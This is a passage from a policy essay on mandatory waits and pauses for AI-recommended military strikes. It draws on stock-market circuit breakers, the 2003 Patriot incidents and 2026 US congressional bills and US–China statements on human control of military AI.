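The usual reply is that regular use and testing make silence less likely. Operators tested the Moscow link every hour, so they knew when it had failed, and the annual naval reviews under the 1972 agreement continued when relations were bad. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) similarly argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing should make a habit of talking. Officers who exchange routine messages every day would also be less likely to need special permission for an urgent one.

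This reply is right about how often silence would occur, but it leaves out how officials would interpret the remaining silences. Suppose they think there is a 10 per cent chance that China is preparing an attack, and that it would ignore 90 per cent of calls if it were. If a peaceful China would ignore half of all calls, silence should raise their estimate only to about 17 per cent. If regular practice cut that share to 5 per cent, silence should raise their estimate to about 67 per cent. In 100 such crises, practice would cut the number of misleading silences from 45 to 4 or 5, but each one would be much more alarming.

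Practice is still worthwhile given these numbers, but the two governments should also make it easier to explain why a reply has not come. They could authorise duty officers to confirm that a message has arrived without commenting on it. A government that was still checking the facts could then say so at once, and its rival would not have to guess the reason for its silence.

The minimum decision time should also end at a fixed moment, whether or not the other side has replied. If the wait lasted until a reply came, a state could protect itself from attack indefinitely by never answering. If silence ended the wait early, a government that was slow because it was checking carefully could bring on the strike the wait was meant to prevent.

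## Stock-market circuit breakers and speed bumps

American stock exchanges have imposed waits on traders since 1988, and researchers can study the effects of each wait because the exchanges log every trade. Some waits are circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically when prices move beyond a set limit. Others are speed bumps, which delay every order by the same tiny amount regardless of price movements. A minimum decision time for every AI-assisted strike would work like a speed bump, while an agreement to stop once fighting passed some threshold would work like a circuit breaker.

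### The crash of 6 May 2010

That September, the two American market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published their joint account of the crash. Share prices had been falling all day on worries about Greek debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini futures, worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts follow the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, with no limit on price or time.

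Those instructions created a feedback loop. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within milliseconds, bought some of the contracts and began passing them back and forth among themselves. Trading volume rose, so the program sold faster, even though few buyers were keeping the contracts. In the 14 seconds before 2:45:27, the high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The futures fell more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes.

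At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused trading in the futures for five seconds. In the previous half-second, sales of about 1,100 contracts had cut the price by more than 1 per cent. Buyers came back during the pause, the futures reopened slightly higher, and within minutes the price had risen by nearly 4 per cent.

The pause covered only the futures. Many firms' trading systems had also paused automatically because prices were moving so violently. That left fewer buyers for individual shares, some of which kept falling after the futures had started to recover. A few shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices that differed by at least 60 per cent from those at 2:40 p.m.

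Nobody can know whether the futures would have recovered without the pause. An advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but that five seconds might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. In five seconds, a computer can reassess a price thousands of times, while a person can barely read the screen. This matters for the recent proposal to require a five-second wait before AI-recommended strikes.

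### The American rules and the halts of March 2020

The market-wide circuit breaker did not stop the 2010 crash. The Dow Jones average of 30 large companies fell about 9 per cent, short of the 10 per cent that set off the first trigger. Even a 10 per cent fall would not have halted trading, because that trigger stopped applying at 2:30 p.m., two minutes before the fund began to sell.

Regulators have since lowered the triggers and extended the hours when they apply. The SEC's *Stock market circuit breakers* sets out the current rules. A fall of 7 or 13 per cent in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close stops all share trading for 15 minutes, but neither halt applies from 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20 per cent at any time closes the market for the rest of the day. A separate rule keeps each share's price within a band and pauses trading in that share for five minutes if the price stays at the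 edge of the band.

The exchanges took several attempts to reach these numbers. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by a panel of exchanges advised by trading firms, gives the history. The first triggers, set in 1988, were in points on the Dow, and a fall of 250 points was then about 12 per cent. By October 1997 the exchanges had raised the first trigger to 350 points, but share prices had risen so much that this was only a 4.54 per cent fall. The Dow had dropped that much on 11 earlier days since 1945. It did so again on 27 October, and trading stopped for half an hour. After trading resumed, the Dow fell another 200 points in 24 minutes, which closed the market for the day.

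A treaty with a trigger of 100 strikes a day could go out of date in the same way, because AI has raised the number of strikes a large air force can carry out on an ordinary day of war.

The 1997 halts were the only ones until March 2020, when the pandemic set off the 7 per cent trigger four times in ten days.

| Date | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
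| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The third halt came one second after the market opened at 9:30. Prices went lower after every halt, but a circuit breaker is meant to prevent panic, and shares may have had good reason to fall. The MWCB Working Group found that prices swung less from second to second once trading reopened, and that every share in the index was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. It concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. However, the exchanges were judging their own rule, and the market might have calmed anyway.

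*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* uses a difference-in-differences method, which compares how two groups change over the same period, and reports a more mixed result. Shares became more volatile and more expensive to trade just after trading resumed, but trading volume rose, and investors bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest.

### China's four-day experiment

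China introduced a circuit breaker on 1 January 2016, after the CSI 300, its main index of large companies, fell 45 per cent in three months the previous summer. A 5 per cent move in either direction stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent move ended it for the day.

On 4 January, the first trading day, the index hit the 5 per cent trigger at 1:12 p.m. Trading resumed for less than seven minutes before the index hit the 7 per cent trigger. On 7 January the first halt came at 9:42 a.m. and the second at 9:58, about a minute after trading had resumed. By then, share prices were 12 per cent below their end-of-December level in Shanghai and 15 per cent below it in Shenzhen, according to BOFIT (2016), a research institute at the Bank of Finland. The securities regulator suspended the rule that evening.

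Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) reported that Deng Ge, the regulator's spokesman, said the circuit breaker was not the main cause of the slump but had done more harm than good. In a statement in Shanghai Daily's *Regulator dumps circuit breaker*, the regulator blamed a "magnet effect", in which investors who expect a halt sell early for fear of being unable to sell later, and their selling pushes the index down to the level that triggers the halt.

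### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

In *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, Jian, Zhu and colleagues looked for this rush in minute-by-minute data from the Chinese futures market. They compared the last ten trading days before the rule with the four days on which it applied. In the main futures contract, they found 13 sudden price jumps in 2,700 minutes without the rule (0.48 per cent of minutes) and 10 in 624 minutes with it (1.60 per cent). The chance of a jump in a given minute also rose by about 1.2 percentage points for each percentage point that the index moved closer to the trigger. They found no such link in a comparison period when the index fell as far without a circuit breaker.

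Other signs of a rush were missing. Even very close to the trigger, the price was about as likely to rise in the next minute as to fall, and ordinary volatility did not increase. The result is also based on ten jumps and did not hold for one of the three futures contracts. Jian and colleagues write that no major economic news came out on those days, but China published weak manufacturing figures on 4 January and its central bank lowered the yuan's reference rate sharply on 7 January.

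In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) offer the fullest explanation of why prices might move toward the level that triggers a halt. They modelled a market mathematically, with and without a circuit breaker. Investors cannot sell during a halt if bad news arrives, so the prospect of one makes holding shares riskier. As the price nears the trigger, some investors sell to avoid being caught, and the price must drop far enough to persuade others to buy, which brings it closer still to the trigger.

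The researchers then checked the model against trading in E-mini futures from 2013 to 2020. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* reports that volatility rose as the market neared a trigger, and rose faster the closer it came. Trading volume also increased, and sharp falls became more likely. This fits the model, but a market near its trigger has by definition already dropped a long way, and steep falls are usually volatile with or without a circuit breaker.

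Evidence from March 2020 points against a magnet effect, in which prices are pulled towards a trigger. Researchers at the WFE, the exchanges' global trade body, found that traders tended to trade less aggressively just before the halts. The MWCB Working Group also saw no magnet effect, noting that the index fell past 7 per cent on four days but never reached 13. This is some evidence against a pull towards the 13 per cent trigger, but it proves little about the 7 per cent trigger, which cannot operate twice in a day. A better example for the 7 per cent trigger is 11 March, when the index fell 6.07 per cent and then turned back.

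The two countries' rules may explain much of the disagreement. China set its first trigger at 5 per cent, in a market that normally swings more than the American one, and its second only two points higher. After the first halt, investors knew that another small fall would prevent any selling until the next day. In the United States, the second trigger is six points above the first and halts trading for only another 15 minutes. Hui Chen, who led the modelling work, told Vereckey that a trigger set too tightly can backfire, and that regulators should look for direct signs of market malfunction as well as monitor prices. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* reaches a similar conclusion from theory alone, finding that halts based on volatility cause less of a rush than halts based on price.

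### Speed bumps and batch trading

Circuit breakers don't stop traders from racing to be fastest on a normal day. In 2010 Spread Networks finished a cable between Chicago and New York that cost about $300 million and cut the round trip for a message from 16 milliseconds to 13. Traders paid to use it because prices in the two cities move together. When S&P 500 futures rise in Chicago, the first trader to reach New York can buy a fund that tracks the same index before its price catches up.

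The American exchange IEX, which began trading in 2013, slows fast traders by 350 millionths of a second, mostly by sending their orders through 38 miles of coiled optical fibre. For example, a pension fund may have left an order at IEX to buy a share at the current market price. If the price drops elsewhere, a fast trader may rush to sell to the fund at the old, higher price. While the trader's order is still in the coil, IEX receives the new price by a direct route and corrects the fund's order.

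The delay protects the fund only because IEX uses that time to update the price. Delaying everybody equally does not change who comes first, since a trader who enters the coil a microsecond ahead also leaves it a microsecond ahead. Similarly, if a minimum decision time made two states both wait ten minutes, the one that started first would still strike first.

In a 2015 paper, the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed a way to remove the advantage of being first. Exchanges would collect all the orders that arrive within, for example, a tenth of a second and execute them together at a single price. A trader who is a microsecond faster would almost always land in the same batch as everyone else, and would have to compete by offering a better price.

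They also measured the race between Chicago and New York. A typical chance to profit from a gap between prices in the two cities lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 in 2011. The profit from each chance hardly changed. Firms were spending more and more to compete for the same profits, about $75 million a year for that one pair of products.

Budish later studied London Stock Exchange records with Matteo Aquilina and Peter O'Neill. The records included the failed orders of traders who lost each race. In nine weeks of 2015 they found about one race a minute for each large company's shares, typically decided by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Six firms won more than 80 per cent of the races. The races cost other investors about 0.0042 per cent of the value traded, or $4.20 per $100,000. Across the world's stock markets, that would come to about $5 billion a year.

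Exchanges have been slow to adopt batch trading, and some have abandoned it. Taiwan's main exchange matched orders in batches every few seconds for years, then switched to continuous trading in March 2020. An exchange that slows down alone may lose business to its competitors, much as a state may fear losing a battle if it slows down alone.

Military speed is only partly a race of this kind. If two air forces both halve the time they take to approve strikes on each other's bases, the change may benefit neither. But a faster defence against missiles saves lives even if the enemy becomes faster too.

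### What an exchange can do that rival states cannot

Scharre has pointed out that states have no regulator to halt a flash war. He told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 that he found a speed limit on war appealing but did not know how anyone would impose one.

An exchange owns the computers that process its trades, so when it halts trading, nobody can gain an advantage by continuing to trade there. Rival states control their own weapons, so each would have to trust the other to pause.

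Even the American exchanges did not stop trading at the same moment in March 2020. The CME does not receive the data feed that announces halts in share trading, so its staff waited on a conference call and stopped futures trading by hand. This took about a minute each time, and traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts in the gap. The delay occurred despite advantages that rival armed forces would lack. The exchanges had opened the call before prices reached the trigger, they take part in regular tests of the system, and their regulators work together.

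A market also has a trigger that nobody disputes, because the value of the S&P 500 is published every second. *Preventing a flash war*, written by an army officer, a mathematician and a former bond trader for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, suggests a military substitute based on measures of escalation such as the number of combatants, fronts and types of weapon. If the measure rose too quickly, AI systems on all sides would pause or scale back their attacks, while surveillance continued.

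They acknowledge that a pause could help an aggressor who gains ground without triggering it. They propose counting subtler kinds of aggression as triggers and allowing defenders a proportionate response. Both additions would give the two sides more to argue about, and each side would probably claim to be the defender. A pause in AI-assisted strikes also would not stop tanks from advancing, whereas nobody's position changes during a trading halt.

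Exchanges can also undo mistakes. Besides the trades they cancelled in 2010, they cancelled about 5,000 options trades that went through after the March 2020 halts had begun. A military strike can't be undone once it has landed, so a rule that takes effect only after the damage has started is less useful in war than in a market, and a wait before each strike is more useful.

### Whether a coming pause could provoke an attack

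Suppose two states at war agree that all AI-assisted strikes will stop for six hours once either side has carried out 100 in a day. A commander who has made 90 strikes and has 30 targets left can hit only ten more before the pause. Like investors who sell early when they fear a trading halt, he would probably rush, striking the most important targets first and checking them less carefully than usual.

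War adds a motive that markets lack, because whoever strikes last before the pause gains six hours in which the enemy cannot strike back. Both sides would want to launch their heaviest attack just before the hundredth strike, and each would expect the other to try.

The market studies suggest that rivals could reduce the rush by setting the trigger far above the normal pace of fighting and keeping the pause short. A short pause would make the last strike before it less valuable, though still worth having. A wait that applies to every strike avoids the problem, because commanders have no threshold to beat and wait just as long whether they order a strike today or tomorrow. A speed bump is therefore a safer model for rivals than a circuit breaker, as long as it applies all the time. If the wait began only when someone declared a crisis, each side would have a reason to strike before the declaration.

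### Pauses in a state's own systems

A state can put circuit breakers in its own software without an agreement with its rivals. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital switched on faulty software that sent millions of unintended orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The SEC already required brokers to have automatic controls that block orders beyond preset limits, and later fined Knight for not having adequate ones.

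A military circuit breaker could halt strike recommendations when the software proposes far more targets than usual, when two sensors give conflicting readings of what is at a location, or when targets arrive faster than officers can review them. Commanders would set these limits in peacetime, so no junior officer would have to argue for a halt during a battle. The first two limits follow Chen's advice, since they respond to signs of a malfunction regardless of the overall level of fighting.

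Such pauses have drawbacks. When trading firms' systems paused automatically in 2010, the shares they stopped buying fell further. A pause in strikes could leave soldiers without support, so sensors and close defence against incoming missiles would have to keep running.

An enemy who knew the limits could also trigger them deliberately, for instance by sending decoys to flood the software with targets. Markets have had a similar problem. In 2016 Navinder Sarao, a London trader, pleaded guilty to misleading other traders by placing large orders he meant to cancel. American prosecutors said he had contributed to the 2010 crash. A state would therefore want to keep its exact limits secret. It could still tell a rival they exist, but the rival could not confirm this.

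## The proposed five-second minimum for AI-recommended strikes

A state can also impose a wait on its own forces by law, without a rival's agreement. In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington policy group, called on Congress to require at least five seconds between a machine's lethal recommendation and the strike. ARI's is the most specific current proposal for a minimum decision time, because it sets a number, cites research to support it and lists exemptions.

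### What the rule would cover

By default, the rule would apply to lethal decisions about people, ships, aircraft and vehicles. It would exclude systems that shoot down munitions already in flight, because the munition's flight time limits how long they have to respond. ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* gives the examples of Trophy, which protects vehicles by destroying incoming rockets within milliseconds, and systems that intercept mortar shells within seconds of a radar detection. Commanders could waive the five seconds when a mission required it, but Congress would have to be notified. The armed services could also set longer waits, for instance where many civilians are nearby.

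ARI's policy paper applies the minimum to "autonomous lethal engagement", which suggests weapons that could otherwise fire without human approval. Its shorter article applies the minimum to any lethal recommendation from a machine. Maven recommends targets and a person approves each strike, so the article's wording would cover it, but the policy paper's might not.

The five seconds would give a person time to approve a strike, not just to veto one. A weapon that fired after five seconds unless somebody stopped it would meet the minimum but defeat its purpose. ARI wants human approval to be the norm and full autonomy to be an exception that a commander has to justify, and that change could matter more than the length of the wait.

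The rule would bind only the United States, and ARI concedes that American forces would be at a disadvantage if China or Russia fielded systems that attack at machine speed. It argues, however, that slow networks already delay many American systems, and that even fast air-defence systems leave their supervisors a few seconds.

A five-second delay would have little effect on most strikes. In that time a ship at 30 knots moves 77 metres and a lorry at 60 kilometres an hour moves 83 metres, while a missile fired from far away takes minutes to reach either. The delay could matter in air combat, where a jet at 500 knots covers 1.3 kilometres in five seconds, and it could decide a fight between small drones at close range. Congress would have to settle whether a drone that explodes on impact counts as a munition, which the rule exempts, or as an aircraft, which it covers.

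### Where the number comes from

ARI chose five seconds as a point between a lower and an upper limit, each drawn from a different kind of research. The lower limit comes from studies of drivers who retake control from a self-driving car. On ARI's reading, people with less than about three seconds cannot form even a basic picture of the situation, and their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds. The upper limit comes from research on soldiers telling friends from enemies, in which a ten-second delay did harm.

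The main driving study, *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017), showed 34 people animated clips of traffic on a three-lane road, each lasting 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds. After each clip, participants placed the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and marked which were going faster or slower than their own. Longer clips helped them count the cars more accurately up to about 7 seconds, and place them more accurately up to about 12. Their estimates of speed were still improving at 20 seconds.

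None of the clips lasted five seconds, so ARI is estimating a value between the results for three and seven. Lu and colleagues decline to recommend any general warning time for drivers, because the time people need depends heavily on how complicated the traffic is. They add that their figures may be too low, because the participants came from an engineering university, had nothing to distract them and knew what they would have to report.

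Other driving experiments suggest that five seconds is much better than two but too short for many people. Lu and colleagues describe one in which few drivers got past a hazard safely with two seconds' notice, while those with five or eight did considerably better. *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* compared warnings of 4, 6, 8 and 12 seconds. Drivers needed at least eight to spot a hidden pedestrian hazard as reliably as when they had been driving all along. Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) say visually distracted drivers need about seven seconds to regain awareness. Drivers also differ widely. EE World reports an experiment by Eriksson and Stanton in which they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when nothing was urgent.

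The evidence for the upper limit is weaker. In *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (2011), Bryant and Smith put 24 volunteers in a simulated battle and told them to shoot only enemies. The volunteers could consult a map of friendly soldiers' positions, which was live in some rounds and lagged by ten seconds in others. With the lagging map, they still hit more than 90 per cent of the enemies but shot at significantly more friendly soldiers.

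The ten-second delay in that experiment made the information old. It did not force anyone to wait before firing, so the result does not set a limit on how long an officer can usefully think. Bryant and Smith also call their choice of ten seconds "somewhat arbitrary". The study does support requiring the screen to keep updating during any compulsory wait. If the screen freezes when the recommendation appears, a longer wait means a decision based on older data.

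The drivers also had everything they needed to report on the screen in front of them. An officer has to judge whether a building still has a military use, who is inside and how many civilians the blast would reach, and the answers may be in another database or may not exist. In ARI's own example, an intelligence officer on a destroyer has time only to read that her software has identified an approaching vessel as a hostile attack craft with 94 per cent confidence. She would like to know whether an intercepted radio signal really came from this vessel, and whether the software's training data included this type of hull. In five seconds she could think of those questions but could not answer them.

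ARI acknowledges much of this. It describes five seconds as the minimum for judgement to be possible, not the best length, and it relies on studies of drivers because there is little research on decisions about AI-recommended strikes. It also wants operators to have better training and screens that explain each recommendation. The evidence supports only the weaker claim that a wait of a few seconds would stop people from approving a strike before they have looked at it.

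### Whether a forced wait improves judgement

Even if people need time to judge a recommendation, forcing them to wait may not make them use the time to think about it. Two experiments outside the military both found some benefit from waits much longer than five seconds.

In 2021 Zana Buçinca and Krzysztof Gajos of Harvard and Maja Malaya of Lodz University of Technology published an experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates. A simulated AI, which was sometimes wrong, advised most of them. Some saw the advice immediately, with an explanation. Others had to wait 30 seconds for it, make their own choice first, or click to ask for it. Taken together, these last three groups followed wrong advice less often than those who saw it immediately. They still followed some of it, and they least liked the designs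 that helped them most. People who enjoy demanding thinking benefited more than others.

Participants had 30 seconds to study the picture before the AI's advice appeared. ARI's five seconds would start after the recommendation, when the officer already knows the AI's answer. A version closer to this experiment would show the officer the image for a set time before revealing the AI's label. That would be slower, but it would give the officer a chance to form a separate opinion.

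In 2022, Charvi Rastogi and colleagues tested the effect of giving people more time after they see an AI's advice. They asked people online to predict students' results with help from an AI, and gave them between 10 and 25 seconds for each case. When the AI was wrong, people with more time departed from its answer more often. This is better evidence for ARI's basic idea, since the participants could already see the advice. But even the shortest time was twice ARI's minimum, and participants were allowed that time rather than made to wait by a locked button.

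Neither experiment used trained officers, and no one's life depended on the answers. Officers might take the task more seriously than online volunteers, but they might also be more tired and under pressure from superiors to approve targets quickly. Before fixing a number in law, Congress could have the Pentagon test several. Officers in an exercise could review the same mixture of correct and incorrect recommendations with no wait, with waits of 5, 30 and 120 seconds, and with the recommendation hidden at first. The Pentagon could then compare how many incorrect recommendations, and how many correct ones, officers reject under each condition.

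### The Tornado shot down in 2003

On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed its two crew. ARI cites the case, saying the Patriot operator had less than ten seconds between detecting the aircraft and the missile's impact, and argues that a person in that position merely witnesses the machine's decision. If ten seconds was too short for control, ARI's proposed five-second minimum looks too short as well. ARI accepts that the minimum would not by itself have prevented the shooting.

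The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, published in 2004, found instead that the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. If so, they could have obeyed a five-second rule without changing anything they did.

The exemption for incoming munitions creates a bigger difficulty, because it would depend on a classification by the same software whose mistakes the rule is supposed to catch. The Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the crew believed it was coming straight at them. A rule that exempted fire against incoming missiles would therefore have exempted this shot.

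More time might still have saved the Tornado. The inquiry thought that if the crew had held their fire, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. Waiting can therefore help even without further deliberation, because new data may arrive. But waiting would have been dangerous if the object had been a missile. The inquiry also found that the aircraft's identification signal was not working and that the battery lacked communications equipment that would have given its crew a wider picture of the airspace. A link to another radar might have let them check the object quickly enough to be safe whether it was an aircraft or a missile.

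A second Patriot accident in the same war involved a different error, which the human-approval part of ARI's proposal addresses more directly. After the loss of the Tornado, the Army kept its launchers on standby so that firing would take a deliberate step. ARI recounts that a tactical director then ordered launchers to "ready" in preparation. The system was in a mode where readying them triggered an automatic engagement, and the director either did not know this or forgot it. A rule requiring separate human approval could have interrupted that sequence. Five seconds on a clearly labelled screen might have been enough for the director to see that the system was about to fire.

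### The strike on the school in Minab

A five-second minimum would probably have made no difference to the American strike on the girls' school in Minab in February 2026, because the error apparently came from outdated American intelligence. In March, several senators, including Chris Van Hollen and Tim Kaine, wrote to Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth to demand answers.

Even if AI recommended the target, which remains unclear, the rule would probably not have delayed the strike. The strike hit a fixed building on the first day of a planned campaign, so staff very likely chose the target and prepared the missile well over five seconds before launch.

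A useful rule for such targets would depend on the age of the evidence. The software could refuse to accept an approval until an analyst had compared the target with an image taken in, say, the past 30 days. The software would still impose a delay, but it would end when the analyst finished the check rather than when a timer ran out. The check might take ten minutes if a recent image existed and a day if a satellite had to take one, and a strike on a building can usually be delayed that long.

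A label giving the date of the last image would be less burdensome, but Bryant and Smith's experiment suggests it might not be enough. In one round, they told the volunteers that their map was ten seconds out of date, but the volunteers still shot at friends about as often as they did without the warning.

### One operator and 100 recommendations an hour

A minimum decision time does not give an operator more time if recommendations keep arriving at the same rate. Suppose one operator must handle 100 recommendations an hour. That leaves an average of at most 36 seconds for each, whether the legal minimum is zero, five or twenty seconds. If the minimum were above 36 seconds, the operator could not keep up, and the commander would have to assign more people, accept a backlog or drop some of the targets.

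A five-second minimum would affect this operator only if he was approving some recommendations faster than that. If he spent one second on each, the rule would add 400 seconds of waiting per hour, or less than seven minutes. That would interrupt the rapid clicking that the American Maven user described to Manson, but it would not have changed the reviews reported from Gaza, which took 20 seconds per person, four times the minimum.

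If the system were 94 per cent accurate, as in ARI's destroyer example, about six of the 100 recommendations would be wrong. The operator would have 36 seconds to check each one. Finding an error might take a telephone call or a new image, so the operator would need to spend much longer on the doubtful cases and less on the obvious ones. A uniform five-second wait does not encourage operators to divide their time this way.

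The pressure is likely to grow. Small Wars Journal's *Gillibrand Bill Puts a Human in the Loop* (2026) cites a report in The Economist that American engineers expect targeting systems to go from 400 to 5,000 targets, a rate "beyond human scope". If 5,000 is a daily figure, one person could approve them all in just under seven hours under a five-second rule. The table shows how many people longer minimums would require, assuming each works eight hours without a break and reviews one target at a time.

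| Minimum time for each target | Most that one operator could approve in an hour | Operators needed for 5,000 targets a day |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 720 | 1 |
| 36 seconds | 100 | 7 |
| 2 minutes | 30 | 21 |
| 10 minutes | 6 | 105 |

These numbers also depend on when the clock starts. In ARI's article, it starts when the machine makes its recommendation. If 100 recommendations arrived together, all the timers would run out after five seconds, with 99 files still unopened. The operator could then approve those 99 as fast as he could click. To prevent this, the timer would have to start when he opened a file, and he would have to be limited to one open file at a time.

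Capping the number of strikes each officer can approve would limit the workload more directly. A cap of 20 an hour, for example, would leave an average of three minutes for each strike. Officers could spend ten minutes on a doubtful target and one minute on a clear one. The cap would still need a short minimum review time, because otherwise an officer could approve all 20 targets in the first minute.

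### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress introduced several bills on military AI in 2026, but none appears to set a minimum time for approving a strike. Most rely on human judgement, as existing policy does. A Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not clearly define what is appropriate. An officer who only glances at a recommendation before approving it may be able to claim he complied.

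Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, introduced in March, uses nearly the same phrase. Responsible Statecraft reports that the bill would stop the Pentagon from killing with autonomous weapons "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision".

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, introduced on 2 June, would put more weight on approval before a system enters service. The Pentagon would have to designate lethal targeting as a "high-consequence" use of AI, according to the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026 Section-by-Section Analysis* (2026). Any system for that use would need written approval from an under secretary of defence or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Small Wars Journal reports that named people would also have to be able to override the system or shut it down.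 The bill would ban most fully autonomous weapons unless Congress approved them individually, but would allow some supervised defences against missiles and mass attacks. It had no co-sponsors when Gillibrand announced it, and her office planned to offer parts of it as amendments to the annual defence bill, according to Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026).

Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, introduced on 8 June, would set a latest time for an attack, whereas ARI would set an earliest one. Each weapon would have to complete its attack within a designated period and area, or stop until people had evaluated the situation again. This guards against circumstances changing after an attack is approved. If a drone circles for three hours after a commander approves its mission, civilians may have moved into the area by the time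 it attacks, even if the commander took plenty of time to decide.

Schiff's bill would also restrict an uncrewed weapon that lost contact with its operators to targets that a person had already selected. ARI considers lost communications the strongest military argument for autonomy, since a drone that must wait for approval is useless once an enemy jams its link. Schiff's rule would let the drone finish an approved attack, but the rule would be hard to combine with a five-second approval for each strike unless the approval took place before the drone lost contact.

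The text with the best chance of becoming law is in the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the text largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. It keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and that the system must record how it selected targets. The text would also ban using AI in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, and would create a database of failures and near misses.

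The committee's text includes a provision from Senator Mark Kelly on keeping people responsible for lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*). But the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI. The committee would have the Pentagon's testing office check that the systems work against enemies who adapt, but the Pentagon proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds the same year.

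The House passed its own version of the defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The two chambers then had to agree on one text before it could become law. Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urges them to include strong safeguards. None of these accounts reports a final text by early December 2026, so it is unclear which of the AI provisions, if any, will survive.

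Adding ARI's minimum to the committee's text would let investigators measure at least one part of "human judgment." The records would also have to show when the officer opened and approved each recommendation, and what evidence was on the screen in between. American investigators could then see whether officers were checking targets or just waiting for a button to unlock. A rival's inspectors could see this only if Washington gave them access to the logs.

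## The US–China statements on human control of military AI

The bills in Congress would bind only American forces. The United States and China have made statements to each other about keeping people in control of AI, after leaders' meetings in November 2024, September 2026 and November 2026. Each statement concerns who or what makes a decision, and none sets a minimum time for a person to make it.

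### What each government published

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made the earliest statement in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. The White House published the wording, and China's summary of the meeting included the same point. The words on human control from the Washington summit of September 2026 come from *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. There are two accounts of the Shenzhen meeting of 19 November 2026. One is in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which the Chinese government posted on its website. Treasury Secretary Bessent gave the other to CNBC the day after the meeting.

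| Meeting | Who published the words | Operative words | Decisions covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Both governments | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Nuclear use |
| Washington, September 2026 | China | "AI must be kept under human control" | All AI, civilian and military |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | China | "AI always remains under human control" | All AI, civilian and military |
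| Shenzhen, November 2026 | United States (Bessent) | no major operation "without a human being involved" | Military operations, with unclear limits |

The 2024 Lima statement is the firmest because the two leaders made it together and it covers one identifiable decision. A country that let software order a nuclear launch would clearly violate it. The Washington wording is a remark by Xi that his own government reported. Lonergan thinks the remark echoes the Lima statement, but it would be much harder to violate, because almost any system with an off switch is arguably under human control.

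Beijing's official account does not confirm Bessent's version of what the leaders agreed in Shenzhen. According to Xinhua, Xi said that the two countries should communicate more about AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. The account does not mention military decisions or record any agreement by Trump. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes the two leaders' approaches as contrasting, with Trump warning that regulation could hamper innovation.

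China may still agree with Bessent. In June, its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting in Geneva that weapons should remain under human control. Chinese officials also tend to describe such understandings in general terms. In July, a Foreign Ministry spokesman promised to carry out the leaders' "important consensus" on AI, but Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (2026) includes no explanation from him of what it was. However, an American diplomat who accused China of breaking the Shenzhen understanding would have no better evidence of its terms than a television interview with Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary.

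### What counts as a major military action

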